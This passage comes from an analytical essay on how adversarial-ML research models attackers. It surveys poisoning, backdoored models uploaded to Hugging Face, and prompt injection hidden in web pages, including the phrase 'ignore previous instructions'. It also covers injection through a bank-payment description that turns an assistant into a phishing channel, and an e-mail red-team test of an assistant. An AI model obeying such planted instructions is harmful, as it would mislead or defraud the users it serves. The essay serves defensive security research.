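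They conclude that research concentrates on attacks that use a moderate number of queries, while companies usually allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows unlimited queries. Such an attack could therefore work on about 24% of the respondents' systems.

Poisoning papers are further from practice. In 13 of 16 such papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three more. Grosse and colleagues compared this with the share of data that companies took from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and for 20% it made up less than a tenth of their data. At most 11% were in the 10% to 30% range that most of the papers studied, though up to 30% used more.

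Even these figures overstate how much data one attacker could alter. If a company takes a fifth of its data from the web, many different people control those sources, so no one person can alter the whole fifth. But experiments with expired web domains showed that attackers may not need that much, so poisoning is a practical threat even though the papers' assumptions can be unrealistic.

In another respect, companies are more exposed than many papers assume. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) further trained someone else's model on their own data, which gives the model's supplier an opportunity to attack. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 12 studied this arrangement. Nearly 89% of respondents also used open-source code to develop their models, but Grosse and colleagues found few studies of attacks through such code.

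The survey covers only the access that respondents knew about. Most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues also asked how likely respondents were to notice an attack, but the answers were too uninformative to use. They did not invite people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about companies that build assistants on other companies' language models, where prompt injection is a major concern.

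### Attackers seen in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have begun to target people who download models from public collections. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 recently uploaded models from three platforms and watched what each did to the computer. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, the most widely used of the three. Ali and Case describe only two of these as real-world malware. Security researchers also target the platform, so some of the other 39 may have been their tests.

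One of the two posed as a small language model. Its main file should have been about 300 megabytes but was only 10 kilobytes. When someone loaded the file, it connected to the attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case found it, though a download doesn't prove that anyone opened the file. The other collected information about the victim's computer and sent it to outside addresses. By 19 August 2026, Ali and Case had found another 105 malicious models, again including two that they call real-world malware.

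These figures probably miss some cases. Ali and Case ran other scanners on 10,000 of the models, checked the results by hand, and confirmed eight as malicious. Their own tool had caught five of those eight.

The attackers supply the model, as they do in many backdoor papers, but they want control of the computer and don't care what the model predicts. They hide ordinary malicious code in the model file, so a defence that searches the model's parameters for a backdoor would not find the code.

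Prompt injection also occurs on public web pages, but most of it is not theft. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and found hidden or visible instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Including two further sources, they confirmed over 15,000 such instructions. Site operators had written about 78% of these instructions themselves.

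Many of these operators were defending themselves. They wrote about 4,100 instructions forbidding AI systems to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 meant to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. The largest group, about 8,900, was meant to make the AI produce nonsense or otherwise disrupt it. Around 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person, including 48 that recommended a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or an assistant's hidden instructions.

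Site operators are hard to place in a threat model because a company whose agent reads the page sees the operator as an attacker, while the operator may see the agent as the intruder. Either way, the designer of a web agent has to expect web pages to contain instructions aimed at it, and most of these are crude. Khodayari and colleagues tested them on 13 models, which obeyed at most 8% of the time when given the page as plain text and about 1% or less when given the page with its structure intact. Their search for the instructions relied on known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would have missed more original ones.

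Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching the same public archive of web pages. It found pranks, advertising and a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Later reports describe attackers with clearer financial motives. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

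An attacker may be able to plant instructions for an AI assistant without using a website. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested the assistant of a Dutch bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02 with instructions to the assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. This was a security company's test rather than a crime, but it shows how a designer could miss an attacker, because someone who sends a payment never uses the assistant and may not appear on a diagram of it.

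Some assistants do resist attacks. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public invitation to e-mail an assistant and trick it into revealing a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 e-mails, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection.

If the e-mails had been independent attempts with the same chance of success, zero successes in 6,000 would put that chance below about 0.05%. But they weren't independent, because for part of the experiment the assistant read e-mails in batches, and obvious attacks made it treat the rest with more suspicion. It also inferred that it was probably part of a security exercise. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply to e-mails, so most participants had no replies to learn from. Participants in the contest run by Nasr and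 colleagues had more success, but they attacked different systems under different rules. The e-mail test is good evidence that the assistant can resist casual attackers who get no feedback, but weaker evidence that it can resist someone who can practise on a copy of it.

There is less public evidence of competitors copying commercial models, because their queries can look like ordinary use. But providers take the threat seriously enough to hide their models' full reasoning, as in the distillation experiments described earlier.

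### How an attacker can be too strong and too weak

In their survey, Grosse and colleagues found that papers give attackers too much access, while the incidents include attackers whom many papers leave out. These findings are compatible because the first is about how much access attackers have and the second is about which attackers papers consider.

| Part of the attacker | Common assumption in papers | Evidence from practice |
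|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | full knowledge of the model | 4.1% of respondents give outsiders the model and let them submit inputs |
| Budget | can alter 10% to 30% of the training data | few companies take that share from public sources, and no single outsider controls all of it |
| Capability | small changes to a given picture | phishers crop, blur or remove whatever they like |
| Position | user or contributor of data | also model suppliers, website operators and people who send payments |

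An attacker's extra strength in one row cannot make up for a gap in another. An attacker who knows every parameter of a phishing detector but may change each pixel only slightly cannot remove a logo. A phisher can remove the logo without knowing the parameters. Neither attacker covers the other, so a defence that stops the first may fail against the second.

Designers who test against an attacker with unrealistically good access may waste effort or discard a defence that would have worked in practice. If they leave out a position that a real attacker could hold, users may be unprotected even when the defence passes every test. For papers about attacks, assuming too much access is the more serious mistake, because the attack may not be possible on any real system.

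Gilmer and colleagues' objection therefore supports a more careful list of attackers. They recommended studying a wider variety of rules for attackers, each with at least one real system as an example. The papers on stop signs, for instance, had left out the attacker who knocks the sign over.

### What a lack of reported attacks can show

Many practitioners give adversarial attacks low priority because they rarely see them. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why anyone should prioritize adversarial examples when detectors already missed so many attacks that were more common.

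The strength of this evidence depends on how likely somebody is to notice and report an attack. If victims report 1% of attacks, independently of one another, the chance that 100 attacks produce no report at all is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

If an attacker works out that someone's medical record is in a training set, that person would usually have no way to know. A company may not be able to tell someone copying its model from a customer who uses it heavily. The absence of such attacks from an incident database is therefore weak evidence that they don't happen. Absence is better evidence when an attack would cause visible damage, such as a crashed car, or when researchers have looked for the attack, as they did with phishing pages and web pages.

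The possibility of unnoticed attacks is not evidence that they happen, though. It could justify assuming any attacker at all. It is more persuasive when the attacker has a plausible motive and a cheap method. Buying expired domains to poison training data meets the cost condition.

The effort an attack takes is also changing. The head of AI at Sophos thought that engineering many varied examples took more work than calculating each one. Coding agents can now do much of that engineering, and the automated attack programs described earlier also write new attack algorithms. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers were moving from early experiments with generative models to industrial-scale use. Google expects prompt injection to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because of this shift and partly because AI systems that can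 take more actions are more valuable targets.

Attackers compare a method with other ways of reaching the same goal, so making an attack easier does not always make it likely. An easier way to make adversarial stop signs will not matter much while knocking over the sign is easier still. The comparison can change when a company blocks the simple method. Phishers who blur logos have no reason to calculate gradients, but if a new detector could read blurred logos, we could not tell from their old pages what they would try next.

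## Why attackers are left out and what would change it

Few researchers have asked designers of defences why their papers leave out some attackers. The nearest evidence is a survey by Arp and colleagues, in which most respondents agreed that their field lacks awareness of ten common mistakes, including poor threat models. The papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed support this, since they discussed only 22% of the mistakes they contained. Respondents thought some mistakes were easy to avoid, such as a badly chosen performance measure, but they did not count poor threat models among these.

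Researchers cannot explain why they left out an attacker they never thought of, so the evidence for other causes is mostly indirect. A cause counts as documented if researchers have given it as their own reason or measured it, and as plausible if it only fits the pattern of which attackers are left out.

### Borrowed threat models and fixed benchmarks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced public rankings of image classifiers, which had evaluated more than 120 models by 2021. In the best-known ranking, the attacker knows everything about the model and may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. Another ranking limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Croce and colleagues say they started with these two attackers because these were the most studied, and took the limits from earlier papers.

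Borrowing is therefore a documented cause for this benchmark, but only a plausible one for individual papers. Gilmer and colleagues counted more than fifty papers with much the same rules, but researchers may have chosen those rules to get comparable results, out of habit, or because they thought them sensible.

RobustBench also restricts the defences it accepts. It excludes classifiers that give an attack no gradients to follow, make random choices or run a search for each image. Such designs often mask gradients, and Croce and colleagues did not want to rank them without a "time-consuming" attack tailored to each. They do invite outsiders to submit tailored attacks on accepted models, and publish the lowest accuracy found for each model. The benchmark thus sets a minimum standard for the attacker, but a designer who only wants a high rank has no reason to consider poisoned data or a dishonest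 supplier.

### The cost of a separate attack for each defence

The best-documented reason attackers are left out is the time that testing takes. Carlini and colleagues report that when Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defences from the 2018 conference, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Designers already have their own code, so they don't need to rebuild anything until they want to compare their defence with others.

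*RATION* (2026) proposes a way to control what AI agents may do. It tests this defence with attacks developed specifically against it, but tests competing defences only with attacks not tailored to them. The paper warns that this may underestimate how vulnerable the competitors are. The comparison is therefore probably unfair to *RATION*, and a reader who missed the warning could choose a weaker defence.

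Tailored attacks take a lot of work, especially against language models. On images, a researcher could write a short program to find adversarial examples automatically. Nasr and colleagues describe existing automated attacks on language models as slow, costly and hard to tune. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for agents that browse the web, and refines each attack for up to ten rounds without reusing anything learned from another page or defence. Testing five defences on 100 pages this way could take 5,000 rounds. Chu found that most security evaluations of AI agents still use a fixed attack strategy.

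The effort of testing explains why attackers go untested much better than it explains why authors omit them from threat models, because naming an attacker takes only a sentence. That effort may also matter less in future, because agents can automate some attack research. *Claudini* describes its results with such agents as a lower bound on what they can do.

### Authors who test their own defences

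A programming mistake in a defence usually makes the results worse, so the author looks for it, whereas a mistake in the attack makes the defence look better, and the author may take this for success. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. They advise designers to change their frame of mind completely once a defence is finished and try as hard as they can to break it.

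There is some evidence that outsiders test defences better than the designers do. The RobustBench team runs its standard attacks independently of a model's designers, and for almost all the models it found less robustness than the original papers had reported. But the team also used different attacks, so the difference could come from the attacks rather than from who ran them. Separating the two effects would require designers and outsiders to attack the same defence with the same tools and time. Self-testing is therefore a plausible but unproven cause. It doesn't always produce flattering results, since Mohanty and colleagues broke their own defence against planted documents.

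### Studying the model apart from its system

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) looks at the 31 defences against evasion in a widely used IBM toolbox. They all either filter the model's inputs or change the model to cope with them, and none monitors users or limits what they can do.

*Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One* (Mohaisen and Chen, 2019) had already criticized researchers for treating machine learning as a stand-alone component. Its example is malware detection, where software first turns a program into a list of numbers and the model then classifies the list. Some attacks change the numbers directly, but a real attacker would need access to the inside of the detector to do this, and the altered list might not correspond to any program that runs.

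The narrow focus on models is documented, and the re-tests support the idea that it causes designers to leave out attackers. The server that sends each user a different model and the attacker who exploits a duplicate filter both act outside the part of the system that the designers analysed.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that this focus also hides useful defences. They ran two standard attacks on 100 pictures each, and both eventually fooled the model every time. They then added Blacklight, a detector that flags any query closely resembling one of the previous 50. Against a model with adversarial training, the attack that used the model's parameters succeeded unnoticed 7 times, and the one that used only its outputs did so 13 times. When attackers sent 35 rounds of harmless queries between attempts, the attacks succeeded 25 and 23 times respectively. Attackers who left longer gaps almost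 always succeeded.

The detector helps only against attackers who have to test pictures on the live system. Someone with a copy of the model can use it to prepare the picture and then submit it once. Eykholt and colleagues accept that the model must be robust to pictures prepared this way, but point out that many attackers would not have a copy.

### Publication incentives

Zhang argues that journals and conferences reward attacks more than defences, partly because a defence has to hold against every attacker while an attack needs to succeed only once. Every attacker added to the threat model gives the defence another chance to fail. If a defence has a 90% chance of withstanding each of ten attackers, independently, it has only a $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ chance of withstanding all ten. Authors who expect reviewers to reject a defence with any visible weakness therefore have a reason to consider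 fewer attackers.

Eykholt and colleagues discussed the same contrast in 2024 but rejected it as a justification for the current state of the field, because a claim about all attackers is hard to prove without a realistic limit on what those attackers can do. They also describe two defence papers that a conference rejected in 2020. Reviewers dismissed the first as gradient masking, and one reviewer complained that the method merely made attacks harder to design. A reviewer of the second paper asked for adaptive attacks, and the authors replied that they had run some and asked how to build better ones, but received no answer.

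Attack papers can be published with generous assumptions about what the attacker knows. In a paper published in 2023, a nurse or doctor evades a hospital's system for detecting improper access to patient records. The attacker has full access to the detection model. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that even in a weaker version, the attacker knows of 24,749 of one week's record accesses. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140.

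The evidence that these incentives cause omissions is thin. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers in 16 reviews, but the ratio depends heavily on the choice of reviews. Adding up the reviews' separate counts, without removing duplicates, gives 1.4 attack papers for each defence paper. That ratio falls to 1.1 without the review of black-box attacks by Suya and colleagues, and rises to 1.9 without a review of certified defences. A shortage of defence papers also can't explain why seven of the nine ICLR defences re-tested in 2018 relied on masked gradients, since ICLR has slightly more defence papers than attack papers in Zhang's data.

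The two rejections are anecdotes, and Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether those defences worked. The reviewers' suspicion was reasonable, given how defences have fared in re-tests. Incentives can also lead researchers to include attackers, since the spread of adaptive tests shows that they add an attacker once their field expects it. Publication incentives are a plausible cause of omitted attackers, but nobody has shown how much they matter.

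### The case for a narrow threat model

A narrow threat model gives researchers a problem precise enough to measure progress on. In the 2018 re-test, the better of the two adversarially trained models kept 47% accuracy on small photographs. By March 2021, the top model on RobustBench kept 66.6% against changes of the same size. Extra training data accounted for some of the gain, but nobody could have measured the gain if each paper had used a different attacker. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) makes a similar point about model stealing, where threat models vary greatly. In evasion research, clear threat models let researchers match attacks with defences and compare results.

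The simple attacker is also a useful first test. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes don't match real threats very well, but think that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. This is certain only if the realistic attacker can do everything the simple one can, which isn't true of a phisher who doesn't know the model's parameters.

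In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe what happens without such limits. The group includes Carlini and Tramèr, who worked on several of the re-tests. In jailbreak research, an attacker may usually send any text, and some papers also allow retraining the model. Researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer, so they often use another language model to judge. A request to repeat a harmful sentence might count as a successful attack, although it reveals nothing new. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams may unknowingly test different versions. Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress.

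No paper can test every attacker. Even the small marketplace example began with 48, and a team that tried to build a strong attack for each might build them all badly.

This is a good argument for testing few attackers, but not for making broad claims afterwards. A paper can say that its classifier resists small pixel changes by someone who knows the model, without addressing poisoning. If it also calls the classifier secure, it makes a claim about attackers it did not consider. Carlini and colleagues ask designers of general-purpose defences to test beyond the usual limits, for instance with rotated pictures.

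### The 2019 guidelines

The guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist for designers, with items such as stating a precise threat model, attacking the complete defence, and releasing the code and trained models. Several items are checks for broken attacks, such as confirming that doubling the number of steps in an attack does not raise its success rate.

Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in broken evaluations they knew of. That is evidence from hindsight, and they warn that the list is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences fail at least one. Adaptive tests became more common around the time of the guide, but the increase had begun a year earlier, and the 2020 re-test still broke defences that had been tested this way.

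The basic checks need little more than computing time, while a good adaptive attack takes skill and weeks of work. The checklist is better at revealing attackers that a paper didn't test against than attackers missing from its threat model. It includes a requirement that the attacker be realistic but has no item on who else could act on the system, so it would probably not have led anyone to consider people who forge watermarks or make false accusations.

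### Reporting several attackers and listing exclusions

Researchers could report a separate result for each relevant attacker. The distillation experiments by Libon and colleagues are good evidence for doing so, because the same defence looked effective or useless depending on the attacker's budget and access. Each additional attacker requires a competent attack, so the work grows quickly unless the results for some attackers also apply to others.

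Authors also need to combine results correctly. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half. A table with a row for each attack shows 50% accuracy twice, but someone who can run both attacks reduces accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each picture before averaging:

$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ f(a(x))$$

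Here $f(a(x))$ is 1 if the classifier is right about picture $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The minimum should cover only attacks that one attacker could carry out. Chu adds that papers on AI agents should report false alarms, which most don't. A defence that stops 95% of attacks but blocks 40% of legitimate actions is of little practical use.

A table of the attackers a paper considers and excludes, with a reason for each exclusion, would take up less than a page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* already states that it excludes pixel-level changes and attacks through a compromised user or browser, so a company worried about infected browsers can see that it needs other evidence.

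No controlled study has tested whether such a table reduces omissions. It can contain only attackers its authors have thought of, and they could use it to exclude inconvenient ones, much as participants in the study of STRIDE assumptions mostly used assumptions to exclude threats. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding security to the documentation for machine-learning models, but it also reports that even practitioners who know about attacks struggle to judge the security of their own systems, which limits what a form can achieve. The strongest argument for the table is that it gives reviewers something specific to dispute.

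### Independent re-tests and bounties

Independent re-tests have the best record of any remedy, since they exposed most of the failures described in earlier sections. But they are scarce. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that there was one re-test paper for every ten papers proposing defences. The website RobustML collected designers' claims for volunteers to test, but Croce and colleagues found that volunteers tested them too rarely to keep the site up to date. RobustBench avoids this problem by running standard attacks on every model it lists, but this means the attacker is fixed.

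Designers can make re-tests easier by publishing their trained model and a script that runs the whole defence with one command. But re-tests that stay within the designers' threat model can find only attackers that it covers and the designers didn't test. To find attackers that the threat model omits, researchers have to question the threat model itself, as Liu and colleagues did with false claims of ownership.

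A developer can offer a bounty to outsiders who find a working attack. The closest evidence comes from contests like the one run by Nasr and colleagues, where people broke defences in scenarios that had resisted the automated search. Unlike a contest, which ends on a fixed date, a bounty can stay open as attacks improve. Developers have to pay for prizes and for staff to check submissions, and an unclaimed prize may only mean that the prize was too small. The rules also determine what people look for. If a bounty pays only for prompts that defeat a filter, nobody earns anything by pointing out that a supplier could replace the filter. Developers could offer a smaller prize for a convincing description of a missing attacker, but there is no evidence yet on how well that would work.

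### The UK principles for evaluating safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* are for companies that develop advanced AI systems. They cover safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but not protection against theft of the model. The institute recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the threat actors and assumptions.
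2. Describe the planned safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either collecting or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The third step can include a bounty. The institute also published a template of questions, so the paperwork is modest, but outside testers and repeated assessments cost more.

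The industry has similar advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) asks developers to state the skills, tools and resources an attack requires, and to consider attackers ranging from novices to advanced groups. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* says the company considered both state and non-state actors. Those two categories include everyone, so a reader can't tell whether the company considered, say, a dishonest contractor.

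The institute drew on its own experience of testing safeguards, not on a comparison between developers who followed the principles and those who didn't. It later wrote in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that a key challenge remained even with more rigorous evaluations. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to connect test results to decisions. A developer hires people to attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort an attacker needs, and enters the estimate into a model of how many people that effort would deter. The developer can update the result while the system is in use. The example concerns a hypothetical company, so it shows how the argument would work but provides no evidence that using it prevents harm. The estimated risk would not include harm from any attacker missing from the model.

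Of the five steps, regular reassessment is the most useful against attackers who wait for better methods. It works only if the developer can still change the safeguard, as with a model that runs on the developer's servers. It would not have helped people who had already posted their cloaked photographs.
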